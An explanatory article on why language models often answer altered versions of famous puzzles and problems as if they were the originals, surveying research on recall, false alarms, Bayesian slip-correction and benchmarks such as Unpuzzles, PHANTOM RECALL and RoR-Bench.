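# How language models tell a familiar problem from a tricky variant

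## Familiar problems, altered versions and traps

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, do well on famous puzzles and textbook problems. They often do worse when someone changes one detail so that the usual answer is wrong. They also sometimes make the opposite error and treat a plain question as if it were a trick question. Many of the best-known examples come from one old puzzle about crossing a river.

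The puzzle dates back at least to the ninth century. A farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds the farmer and one of the three. If left without the farmer, the wolf will eat the goat, and the goat will eat the cabbage. So the goat must go first. The farmer can't leave the goat with whatever crosses second either, so he brings the goat back and takes it across again at the end. He makes seven crossings in all, three with the goat, one with the wolf, one with the cabbage and two alone.

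In June 2024 the mathematician Timothy Gowers gave ChatGPT a much easier question, which the website FavTutor reprinted. A farmer wants to cross a river with two chickens in a boat that holds one person and two animals, and Gowers asked for the minimum number of crossings. The answer is one, since everyone fits in the boat and nothing in this version eats anything. ChatGPT got it wrong, and users soon shared similar failures. According to The Decoder's *LLMs give ridiculous answers to a simple river crossing puzzle*, some answers ran to five crossings. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, produced a plan with nine after a user had told it that the farmer did not need to cross at all.

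The news site DailyAI added that Meta's assistant called the altered question a "classic puzzle" while answering it wrongly, so it may have mistaken the question for the original. One user reported a correct answer after leaving out the word "trips", but had also asked for the fastest way across and for step-by-step reasoning, so we can't tell from the screenshot which change made the difference.

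Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) describe one such failure in more detail in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They took a puzzle in which four people with supplies must cross in a boat that carries 100 kg, and raised the limit to 300 kg. The people and supplies weigh 290 kg in total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights correctly and wrote that the total was within the limit. It then wrote that they could not all cross at once and worked out a schedule of five crossings.

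These are all past failures, from models of 2024. Malek and colleagues already found that newer models, and models trained to reason at length, did better on puzzles of this sort. The benchmark in *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) makes the river harder to cross instead of easier. It describes a version with a 60 kg passenger, a 70 kg raft and a dove that provides 5 kg of lift when held, so the textbook solution fails.

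The weakness remains, though. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) reports tests on physics problems set outside the conditions where the usual formula works. For example, the textbook formula for a pendulum's period holds only for small swings. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 13 points lower on the altered problems than on their originals, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 showed no detectable loss. On a different set of problems in the same paper, however, both GPT models and MiniMax-M3 lost between 12 and 32 points. Showing no loss on one set of altered problems is therefore weak evidence that a model will show none on another.

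### Recall and working out

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, the training data, and then train it further on how to respond to people. Web pages that contain a famous puzzle usually contain the solution too, so a model that predicts such pages well will tend to produce the solution when given the puzzle, whether or not it could have worked it out from the puzzle alone. Producing a stored answer or method in this way is called recall. A familiar problem is one whose wording and solution probably appeared many times in the training data, though outsiders can rarely inspect that data to check.

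A correct answer to a familiar problem does not show whether the model recalled it or worked it out. In 2023, the journalist Meghan Bartels tested ChatGPT for Scientific American's *You Can Probably Beat ChatGPT at These Math Brainteasers. Here’s Why*. She gave it a puzzle about finding which of three switches controls a lamp upstairs. ChatGPT immediately gave the standard solution, which involves feeling whether the bulb is warm. The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama pointed out that the answer may have been in the training data.

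Bartels also tried a puzzle about two missiles that start 1,317 miles apart and fly towards each other at 9,000 and 21,000 miles per hour. The task is to find how far apart they are one minute before they collide. Together they cover 30,000 miles in an hour, or 500 miles in a minute, so the answer is 500 miles and the starting distance is irrelevant. ChatGPT found the 500, but then subtracted it from 1,317 and answered 817. It corrected itself once Bartels called the starting distance a red herring, but made the same error when she turned the missiles into boats and changed the numbers. The missile puzzle is a trap, meaning a question whose most obvious reading or method leads to a wrong answer, whether or not it is an altered version of another problem.

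On the usual account, recall is triggered by a problem's surface features, such as its wording, format, names and numbers, rather than by what it logically requires. The question about two chickens keeps the farmer, the river, the small boat and the request for a minimum number of crossings, but drops the only thing that made the old puzzle difficult. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that recall does harm as well as good. In the study, nine models were given the first 40 per cent of well-known riddles and asked to continue word for word. The better the models had memorised a riddle, the more often they solved it, and the less often they solved a version with the trick edited out.

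Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts). Writing out the steps gives a model more chances to use a changed detail, but it does not rule out recall, because a model can recall an argument as easily as an answer.

A puzzle about chameleons shows how this happens. An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The problem is to decide whether they can all end up the same colour. They cannot, because the number of purples plus twice the number of yellows always leaves the same remainder when divided by 3. That remainder is 1 at the start, but it would be 0 if all the chameleons were one colour.

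Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15, so all the chameleons can become maroon after fifteen meetings, each between a purple and a yellow. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, correctly answered yes, but its reasoning was invalid. It used the remainder argument from the original puzzle to show that an all-maroon island is not ruled out, then concluded that the chameleons can reach one. That does not follow, because the remainder argument can only show that an outcome is impossible. The solution never mentions the obvious pairing of purple with yellow, a gap that a grader checking only the final answer would have missed.

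Saying that a model "decides" whether a prompt is the familiar problem or an altered one is a convenient way to describe how its answers depend on the prompt. It does not imply that a separate part of the model does the sorting.

### Four kinds of edit

A variant is a familiar problem that someone has edited. Edits can test different things, and the river puzzle can illustrate most of the differences.

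| What the edit does | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the answer | The wolf, goat and cabbage become a fox, a chicken and a sack of grain | Seven crossings, as before |
| Changes the answer | The boat holds the farmer and two of the three | Three crossings |
| Removes the trick | The farmer has two chickens and a boat with room for both | One crossing |
| Lets an unstated requirement overrule the obvious answer | The car wash is 50 metres away: walk or drive? | Drive, because the car has to be there |

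When a rewritten problem keeps the same answer, a model can still answer from memory, so success shows little. Failure is more informative, because it means that the model's success on the original depended on the wording. Malek and colleagues took puzzles that they had already made trivial and changed the setting while keeping the logic. In one, chameleons became football fans who switch clubs. Every model they tested did better on the rewritten version. The models could therefore handle the easy logic, and at least part of their trouble with the trivial puzzles came from the resemblance to famous ones.

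Some edits change the answer but leave some work to do, so the solver has to go through the problem again. For example, if the farmer's boat has room for two items instead of one, the farmer can take the wolf and the cabbage together, come back alone and fetch the goat. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) built 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles, aiming to preserve the reasoning but change the solution. They also describe making the questions as trivial as possible, so variants with a changed answer are not always clearly distinct from those with a missing trick in practice.

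A trivialised variant is a familiar problem edited so that the difficulty disappears. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because his horse is named Friday. If the riddle says he leaves on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain. Even models from 2024 sometimes find the trivial answer. *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving with REAP* (2024), a study of elaborate prompts, describes a model that was given a puzzle in which the boat had three separate compartments for the wolf, the goat and the cabbage. The model correctly proposed a single trip.

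A question with an unstated requirement is different because it usually isn't based on a famous problem. It belongs to a familiar type of question (near means walk, far means drive), but a fact left out of the prompt makes the usual answer wrong. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, call this a hidden constraint and give other everyday cases, such as a cheap copy shop that cannot certify a document. They also show that a small edit can remove the constraint. In one scenario, replacing "couch" with "lamp" reverses the choice that people prefer. Two prompts that differ by one small edit but have different right answers form a matched pair.

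### Missed changes and false alarms

Set what the prompt is against how the model treats it, and there are four outcomes, two of them errors.

| | The model treats it as routine | The model treats it as a trap |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt is routine | Correct | False alarm |
| The prompt is a variant or a trap | Missed change | Correct, if the model also finds the right answer |

A missed change is the error of treating a variant or trap as the routine problem it resembles, such as recommending a walk to the car wash. A false alarm is the error of applying a trick or constraint that the question does not contain. Psychologists use the same table for people who must say whether a faint signal is present, and a Hanover College teaching page labels its cells hit, miss, false alarm and correct rejection. Both errors are misjudgements of the question's content, so they are separate from a model's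 suspicion that someone is evaluating it, which concerns the purpose of the conversation.

Trivialised variants can fit both names. A model that answers "seven" to the question about two chickens has missed the change to the old puzzle, and it has also applied a rule about who eats whom that the new question lacks. Which name is more useful depends on whether the question is compared with the old puzzle or with a plain question about boats. Sometimes only one name fits. Malek and colleagues edited a puzzle about socks in a dark room so that the man needs only one sock for each foot, of any colour, which makes the answer two. o1 added a requirement that the colours match and answered four, the number that guarantees a matching pair from three colours. Four solves a different sock puzzle, not the original, which was about black socks.

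A model can miss fewer of the changes that turn familiar problems into traps by raising more false alarms on routine questions, and vice versa. Suppose traps contain more evidence of a catch, on average, than routine questions do, and a model treats a prompt as a trap whenever that evidence passes a threshold. A Claremont Graduate University tutorial has students move such a threshold, with the two averages about 1.8 standard deviations apart. If both kinds of prompt follow a normal curve, a threshold halfway between the averages produces 18 per cent missed changes and 18 per cent false alarms. Lowering it to the average for routine questions cuts missed changes to below 4 per cent but raises false alarms to 50 per cent. The model is no better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, and only a wider gap between the averages would reduce both errors together.

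This is an idealisation, but in practice a model that always recommended driving would never fail the car-wash question, and it would be wrong whenever someone only wanted to buy a gift card there. Li and colleagues therefore measure selectivity, which is how much more often a model chooses the constrained action when the constraint applies than when it does not. A model that always says "drive" has a selectivity of zero.

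In the matched pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the constrained action in essentially every trial where the constraint applied, but also in 18 per cent of trials where it was absent. Llama 4 Scout missed the constraint in 20 per cent of trials and applied it needlessly in 39 per cent. More caution would have reduced its misses but increased its false alarms. Its selectivity was 0.41, half that of Claude Opus 4.6.

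## Why familiar wording favours a stored answer

Nearly every web page that opens with a farmer, a wolf, a goat and a cabbage gives the usual puzzle and solution. Altered versions are so rare that getting them wrong adds very little to a model's total error in training, so a model can learn to predict the usual answer without being bad at logic. It can keep predicting that answer even when a word looks out of place, because odd words on web pages can come from misprints and careless retellings as well as deliberate changes.

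How much an odd word should count depends on how common variants are and how easily the word could be a mistake. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines these two factors.

### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. Of every 1,000 texts that open like a certain famous puzzle, 999 are the original and one is a deliberate variant, so the prior odds are 999 to 1 for the original. Then one word differs from the usual text. A writer who meant the original would produce that word by a slip with probability 0.01. A writer who meant a variant would produce it with probability 0.5. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of those two probabilities:

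999 × (0.01 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 20

The word is fifty times more likely to appear in a variant than in the original, but variants are so rare that the odds still favour the original by about 20 to 1.

Now suppose the prompt also says outright that the puzzle differs from the well-known one. Hardly anyone writes that by accident, so the 0.01 falls to 0.0001, and the odds become about 5 to 1 in favour of a variant. The table shows two more cases.

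| What the text contains | Calculation | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|
| One altered word | 999 × 0.01 ÷ 0.5 | 20 to 1 for the original |
| One altered word and a statement that the puzzle differs | 999 × 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 | 5 to 1 for a variant |
| Two altered words, with independent slips | 999 × 0.02 × 0.02 | 2.5 to 1 for a variant |
| One altered word, where half of all such texts are variants | 1 × 0.01 ÷ 0.5 | 50 to 1 for a variant |

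On this account, one-word edits should cause the most trouble, and they are the kind that people who write test questions like best. The source of the text matters even more, because variants are rare on the web but common in prompts from people testing a chatbot. A model whose predictions reflect how rare variants are on the web will therefore often be wrong in a test.

The calculation describes the problem a model is trained to solve. A model may behave similarly without performing the multiplication. The calculation is consistent with Fascendini and colleagues' finding that models made more errors on the altered versions of riddles they had memorised better.

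### Common tasks and likely answers

The best-known test of this idea comes from McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the journal PNAS published in 2024. Autoregression here means predicting the next word from the words before it. Their argument uses the same rule. For a given input, the most probable output is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

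The second factor is how probable the output is as text, regardless of the question. If a task has only one right answer, this factor should make no difference, because the first factor is zero for every other output. But a trained network rarely assigns exactly zero to anything, so when the first factor doesn't clearly favour one output, the second gives common text an advantage even if it is wrong.

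One test of GPT-4 used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3. GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of messages with a shift of 1, 76 per cent with a shift of 3, about half with a shift of 13, and less than 3 per cent with any other shift. These three shifts are the most common in a large public collection of web text. A program that counted along the alphabet would not succeed with shifts of 1 and 3 but fail with a shift of 2.

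Accuracy also depended on how likely the answer was. With the shift fixed at 13, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13 per cent when the answer was an improbable jumble of words.

One of the cipher experiments resembles an altered puzzle. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in ordinary sentences, then encoded them. One decoded message should have read "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", but GPT-4 wrote "own". Both models produced the usual sentence more often than the altered one. GPT-4 could barely decode messages with a shift of 10, and sometimes produced famous text instead. It turned a message about a professor who founded a university into the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

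The sorting experiments help to rule out the possibility that rare tasks are simply harder. GPT-4 put 80 per cent of word lists into alphabetical order correctly but only 32 per cent into reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. For numbers, web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82 per cent on ascending order and 80 per cent on descending. Sorting backwards is therefore not hard in itself. The frequencies are estimates because they come from public text collections, not GPT-4's own training data.

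However, GPT-4 had trouble decoding the messages in the cipher tests, whereas an altered puzzle is in plain English. The cipher results therefore show that the model favours likely text when the input is unclear to it, but not that it does so when the changed word is easy to read. McCoy and colleagues also claim only that unlikely cases are harder for models, not that models can't handle them.

Training for reasoning weakens the effect. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of OpenAI's o1. GPT-4 had got 3 per cent right on the rare task of forming acronyms from the second letters of words, while o1 got 99.9 per cent. But o1's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 92 per cent for the most probable answers down to 47 per cent for the least probable. It also used far more reasoning tokens on second-letter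 acronyms than on ordinary ones, although it was almost perfect at both. So one task can still be harder for a model than another even when it scores near 100 per cent on both. o1 is now two years old, and its scores don't show how current models would perform.

### Sentence patterns without the meaning

A prompt can resemble familiar text in its grammar alone. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" follows the template adverb, verb, name, verb. In the paper's leading example, a model that answers "France" to this question gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same template.

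Their main experiment gives a more mixed picture. They fine-tuned (trained further) three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts, and gave each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, its own template. The results for the middle-sized model, with 7 billion parameters, were typical:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The usual template, as in training | 92% |
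| The usual template, key words replaced by opposites | 90% |
| The usual template, filled with random words | 22% |
| A template from another subject area | 51% |

Reversing the meaning of the key words hardly changed accuracy, but using a template from another subject area cut it almost in half. Nonsense questions that followed the right template usually failed to produce the stored answer, so "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is an extreme case.

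The design also made templates unusually informative. Shaib and colleagues worded them neutrally, with phrases such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", to avoid giving away the subject. That left the sentence pattern as one of the few clues to which fact the prompt called for, and the models learned to use it. The experiment shows that models can tie grammar to a subject area, but it can't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

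Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in models they had not trained. They took prompts that asked whether a tweet was positive or negative and replaced key words with synonyms. GPT-4o then scored 69 per cent on templates they classed as familiar and 36 per cent on the rest. However, they counted a template as familiar for an item if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. Prompts that worked before rewording will usually do better afterwards than prompts that failed, so some of the gap would appear even if grammar played no part. They also could not confirm that GPT-4o's training had included these templates, and they did not test reasoning models.

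### Is it reasonable to assume a slip?

People mistype, leave words out and misremember puzzles. If the odds are 20 to 1 that a prompt is a botched version of the original puzzle, answering the original seems helpful rather than a failure of reasoning. McCoy and colleagues concede part of this, noting that shifting odd text towards the usual wording is desirable when the oddity is a typo.

Typing errors harm models' answers, so the ability to undo such errors is useful. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026), average accuracy was 61 per cent on clean prompts and almost 7 points lower on prompts with mistyped letters.

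Human readers also correct apparent mistakes in what they read, which psychologists explain with the noisy-channel model. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) gives the example "the mother gave the candle the daughter", which literally means that the candle receives the daughter. Most readers assume that a "to" is missing, because giving candles to daughters is common and a short word is easy to drop. The model again uses Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of the message by the probability of the slip. Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, found that people make fewer such corrections when strange meanings are more likely in the setting. This corresponds to the row of the table in which half of all texts are variants.

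*Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) reports that the December 2022 version of ChatGPT often read implausible sentences as slips for more plausible ones. It gave non-literal readings to 92 per cent of those that a missing "to" could explain. It did so less often when the explanation was an extra "to", which people also treat as a less likely slip. Vicuna, an open model, did not show this difference.

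Models also rely on plausibility when the task gets harder. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, mixed sums into sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender" and then asked who blended whom. They chose models that usually read such sentences literally. When GPT-4o also had to solve the sums, it lost more accuracy on the implausible sentences than on the plausible ones. o3-mini and o4-mini showed the same pattern, but their accuracy stayed close to 100 per cent. Answering that the bartender blended the cocktail is hard to defend as a judgement about what the writer meant, since the sentence was the same whether or not the model had to do the arithmetic.

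So models can make sensible repairs, but this may not explain their errors on altered problems. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Recitation over Reasoning*. They collected 158 pairs of simple text problems in Chinese, each with a well-known problem and an altered version that has a different solution. In one original, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other, and the question is when they meet. In the altered version they drive away from each other, so they never meet. The Chinese sentences differ by a single character.

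More than twenty models scored on average 52 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. Yan and colleagues then added an instruction telling the models that the problems were correct and should be read strictly literally. The gap only shrank to 47 points, though the instruction should have removed most of it if the models had been silently correcting supposed typing errors. Among the leading reasoning models, o1 gained the most on the altered problems, going from 30 to 41 per cent. Gemini 2.0 Pro gained 11 points on the altered problems but fell from 82 to 44 per cent on the originals. Some models became pedantic and, when asked whether a game was fair, disputed the meaning of "fair".

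Yan and colleagues also showed nine of the models other altered problems with their solutions, which should make variants seem more common. One example raised scores by about 4 points on average, and five raised them by about 10.

These results count against the typing-error defence, at least for models of early 2025, but they don't refute it. In the worked example, an instruction that cut the probability of a slip only tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001, would leave the odds at 2 to 1 in favour of the original. A defender of the models can nearly always find numbers that make a given error look reasonable.

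People also overlook details in familiar questions. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most say two, although the story is about Noah. Psychologists have debated whether people miss the error or notice it and politely answer the question the speaker meant. In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) told 98 participants that some questions could not be answered and included "can't say" among the options every time. The participants still answered 49 per cent of the distorted questions as if the wording were correct. Politeness is a poor explanation when the right answer is on the list. Paying for correct answers in later experiments reduced the errors only slightly.

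### Telling inference from neglect

We need to compare a model's answers across several prompts to tell whether it treated a detail as a slip or failed to use it, because a single wrong answer fits both explanations. If the model is sensibly inferring what the writer meant, it should correct "owl" to "own" more readily than it replaces a whole clause, because people rarely type a clause by accident. It should also stop making corrections when the writer says the change is deliberate, or when several details fit the altered version and none fits the original. A model that fails to use the content will give the stored answer at much the same rate in all these cases. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, describe a model that dismissed the statement "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" as a typo, though it is implausible that anyone would type that sentence by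 accident.

The reasoning should also be consistent. A model that treats a boat's 300 kg limit as a misprint of 100 kg should use 100 kg throughout. In Malek and colleagues' boat puzzle, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted the higher limit but still scheduled several crossings.

When a model sensibly treats an odd detail as a mistake and answers the original problem, it should usually say so. Even if the odds are 20 to 1 that the user meant the original, a model that silently answers it will be answering the wrong question about one time in 21. Naming the odd detail takes only a sentence and lets the user object. It also shows that the model used the detail, though a model that doesn't mention it may have considered it too.

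The best recent evidence comes from Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*. They gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was valid, and the other had a single changed value or assumption that made it impossible. Every reply had to end with "solved" or "cannot solve", and nothing in the prompt indicated that a problem might be flawed.

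In one pair of problems, a loaded beam rests on a bed that can push up but not pull down, so its left end must lift by 3.49 mm. The flawed version gives a gauge reading that puts the end 2.84 mm lower instead. GPT-6 Astra reported the contradiction and answered "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed out the contradiction, but solved the beam without the gauge reading and reported "solved". Claude Haiku 4.5 based its answer on the impossible reading.

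Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 flawed problems. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model stated the flaw and answered a corrected problem. A count based only on the status would have treated all 12 as the same error as Haiku's. On 14 of its 30 flawed problems, the older Claude Sonnet 5 ran a check that exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from the check. AI raters classified the replies, and numerical checks of the answers supported the count of corrected problems.

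When a model says that it is correcting a problem, it looks much more like it has inferred a mistake than overlooked the wording. But these problems were impossible as written, which is strong evidence of a mistake. Most altered puzzles make sense as written, so correcting them is less justified.

The reply options also affected the result. Yang and Wang later retested four models from one provider, replacing the reply "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking the models to name and explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

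## Well-known puzzles whose answer has been changed

Three test sets from 2025 consist mainly of altered puzzles that, unlike the impossible mechanics problems, make sense as written. Of these, Unpuzzles, which Malek and colleagues released in July, best separates the possible causes of failure. It pairs each of 97 well-known logic puzzles and brainteasers with a trivial variant that a person wrote by changing as few words as possible.

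In one well-known puzzle, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third changes every third one, and so on. Ten lockers end up open. In the variant, only the first two people walk past, so 50 lockers stay open. A Gemini model answered ten both times.

Ten models attempted both versions, and four people marked the answers by hand. Every model did worse on the easy version. OpenAI's o3 lost the least, falling from 88 to 74 per cent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost the most, falling from 79 to 18. (The paper's text gives a narrower range of losses than its own table of scores, which is the source of these figures.)

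### A new setting for the same easy logic

The drop could occur because models can't do even the easy reasoning, or because the wording prompts them to use the harder solution. If models solved the same problems in a new setting, that would suggest the wording was the cause. Malek and colleagues therefore made a third version of 64 puzzles whose answers are a number or a choice from a list. They had o1 and a Gemini Flash model rewrite each trivialised variant in a new setting with the same logic and answer, then checked the results and edited some.

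| Model | Original | Trivialised | Trivialised, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 41% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

On average, the nine models scored 68 per cent on the originals, 52 on the trivialised variants and 62 on the versions with a new setting, so the new setting recovered about two thirds of the loss. Some individual gains are small, such as o3's five points, which amount to three puzzles.

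However, the way the puzzles were chosen exaggerates the difference. Writers were instructed to keep a trivialised variant only if large models still got it wrong, while a version with a new setting was kept only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. This selection would produce some of the gap even if the two wordings were equally hard and the models' answers varied by chance. Applying the same filter to both sets would have given a fairer comparison.

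### The original solution in the wrong answer

The content of the answers is more direct evidence of recall. Malek and colleagues had people check solutions from eight models for assumptions or steps that fit the original puzzle but not the variant. They left out o3 and DeepSeek R1 because those two often gave only a final answer. Of the 776 solutions, 447 contained at least one such assumption or step. In 214 cases, the answer was wrong and the solution was almost exactly that of the original puzzle, which the researchers call "delirium".

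The table gives the counts for five of the models, each out of 97 solutions.

| Model | Any leftovers | Wrong, nearly the original solution | Wrong, other leftovers | Right despite leftovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80 | 40 | 33 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 31 | 32 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41 | 14 | 23 | 4 |
| o1 | 38 | 22 | 10 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 20 | 10 | 4 |

GPT-4o got 19 of the 97 variants right (20 per cent), but 13 of those 19 solutions contained leftovers, so its score overstates how often it worked from the prompt. Of o1's 39 wrong answers, 32 contained leftovers, so recall explains most of its errors but perhaps not all.

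A model can also repeat a true principle where it doesn't apply. In a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, Linda is a bright, outspoken woman who cares about social justice. People must decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Bank teller alone is more likely, because adding a condition can't raise a probability. The variant states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the movement. o1 explained the rule about added conditions and chose the bank teller, although neither option adds a condition to the other.

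Sometimes a model reinterprets the details of a variant to justify the original answer. One variant puts two ducks in front of a chicken, two behind it and one to its left, so the correct answer is five ducks. The model o1 answered three, as in the original riddle about ducks in a line, and explained that "the chicken" was a nickname for one of the ducks.

### One puzzle in three versions

The puzzle about chameleons that change colour when they meet shows where a recalled argument stops working. In each version, the question is whether the chameleons can all end up the same colour.

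| Version | Starting numbers | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13 purple, 15 yellow, 17 maroon | No | The remainders on division by 3 always differ |
| Trivialised | 15 purple, 15 yellow, 17 maroon | Yes | Each purple can meet a yellow |
| New setting | 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans, 49 Chelsea fans | Yes | Each Spurs fan can meet an Arsenal fan |

The original proof works only because the three remainders differ at the start. Every meeting shifts all three by the same amount, so they stay different, and the chameleons can never all become one colour because that would require two equal remainders. With 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, two remainders are equal from the start, so the proof does not apply.

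Gemini 1.5 Pro nevertheless answered no to the variant. As in the original solution, it divided each count by 3 and took the remainders, which were 0, 0 and 2. It correctly stated that their sum always leaves 2 when divided by 3. But it then gave 47 a remainder of 1 instead of 2, and concluded that an island with 47 maroon chameleons and no others was impossible. The mismatch was a sign of a mistake, because the sum's remainder depends only on the total number of chameleons, which never changes.

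Correct arithmetic would have removed the objection to an all-maroon island, but the model would still have needed to find the meetings that produce one, and its solution includes no attempt to do so. In the version about football, 31 meetings between Spurs and Arsenal fans turn everyone into a Chelsea fan. It changes both the numbers and the setting, so a better score on it does not show which change helped.

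### Where the reasoning breaks

PHANTOM RECALL, which Mukhopadhyay and colleagues published in October 2025, uses fewer originals and more variants of each. Its 25 originals come from Wikipedia, puzzle forums and collections of brainteasers, and include some riddles that ChatGPT generated and people edited. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe accuracy on the originals as near-perfect. On the 149 variants, o3 scored 60 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58, Claude Sonnet 4 54, Gemini 2.5 Flash 48, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46 and GPT-4o 30. Five small open models ranged from 22 per cent for Mistral 7B to 50 for Qwen 2.5 7B. People graded the first six models and an automatic grader marked the five small ones, so Qwen's lead over GPT-4o may partly reflect the difference in grading.

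Which variants are harder depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed, but missed 25 that the older model solved.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues examined 50 solutions written by the open models to find where the errors occur. They divided each solution into steps, and each step into a premise and a conclusion, which gives four classes.

| | Right conclusion | Wrong conclusion |
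|---|---|---|
| Right premise | Logically sound step | Deductive failure |
| Wrong premise | Fortuitous correctness | Compounded failure |

A fifth class, the declarative statement, covers steps that only restate a clue or an earlier finding. About half of all steps were sound, and between 25 and 35 per cent ended in a wrong conclusion. Fortuitous correctness made up less than 6 per cent.

They also sorted faulty premises by type. The most common type, at 24 to 27 per cent, was insufficient evidence, where the premise was true but did not support the conclusion. Unsupported assumptions made up 21 to 23 per cent, and misrepresented clues 18 to 22 per cent. The rest were errors carried over from earlier steps and explicit assumptions that the model had derived wrongly. GPT-4o automated the labelling and agreed with the human labels only 71 per cent of the time, so the small differences between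 these shares deserve little weight.

These classes show where a solution fails, but not whether a bad premise came from the original puzzle. The model may have recalled an unsupported assumption from the original or made it up. The classes therefore measure recall less directly than Malek and colleagues' count of leftovers.

Some variants are hard to mark because they are open-ended, so Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote 43 of these as "mirror image" versions that keep the story but narrow the possible answers. In one familiar riddle, a dog crosses a river without getting wet or using a bridge, because the river is frozen. The variant takes place on a hot, rainy day, and the dog crosses "without getting a single fur wet". The intended answer is that the dog is bald. In the mirror version, the model has to say whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald.

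A model that fails the open question but passes the mirror version may have been able to use the hot weather without ever thinking of a bald dog. But the mirror version also includes the right answer. The annotators also tested drafts on the models and reworded questions until the responses were no longer ambiguous, so success on the mirror versions partly reflects how the annotators made them.

### School problems and optical illusions

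RoR-Bench, which Yan and colleagues released in April 2025, is the Chinese test in which an instruction to "read strictly literally" did little to close the gap. Seventeen people collected easy problems from the web and edited them, and six moderators checked their work. Each edited problem had to require a different method from the original, so the editors couldn't change only the numbers. About half of the 158 text pairs are mathematical, and the rest involve deduction, planning, common sense or simple games.

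Each model attempted every problem five times, and GPT-4o marked the answers against a key. DeepSeek R1 scored 86 per cent on the original problems and 23 per cent on the altered ones; o1 scored 86 and 30, GPT-4.5 81 and 27, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 77 and 27. Even when one correct answer out of five was enough, o1 reached 43 per cent on the altered problems, against 94 on the originals, so bad luck on single attempts does not explain the gap.

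One of these problems concerns a boat that does 15 km/h in still water, on a river that flows at 3 km/h. In the original, the boat sails downstream for 8 hours, and the question is how long the return trip takes. The boat covers 18 × 8 = 144 km and returns at 12 km/h, which takes 12 hours. In the altered version, the boat drifts downstream for 8 hours. It moves only with the current and covers 24 km, so the return takes 2 hours. o1 still added the boat's own speed to the current, got 144 km and answered 12 hours.

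RoR-Bench also has 57 pairs of image problems, mostly based on famous optical illusions. One picture contains identically shaded diamonds, but the picture as a whole seems to darken towards the bottom. The altered question is whether each diamond darkens towards the bottom, and the correct answer is no, because each one gets lighter.

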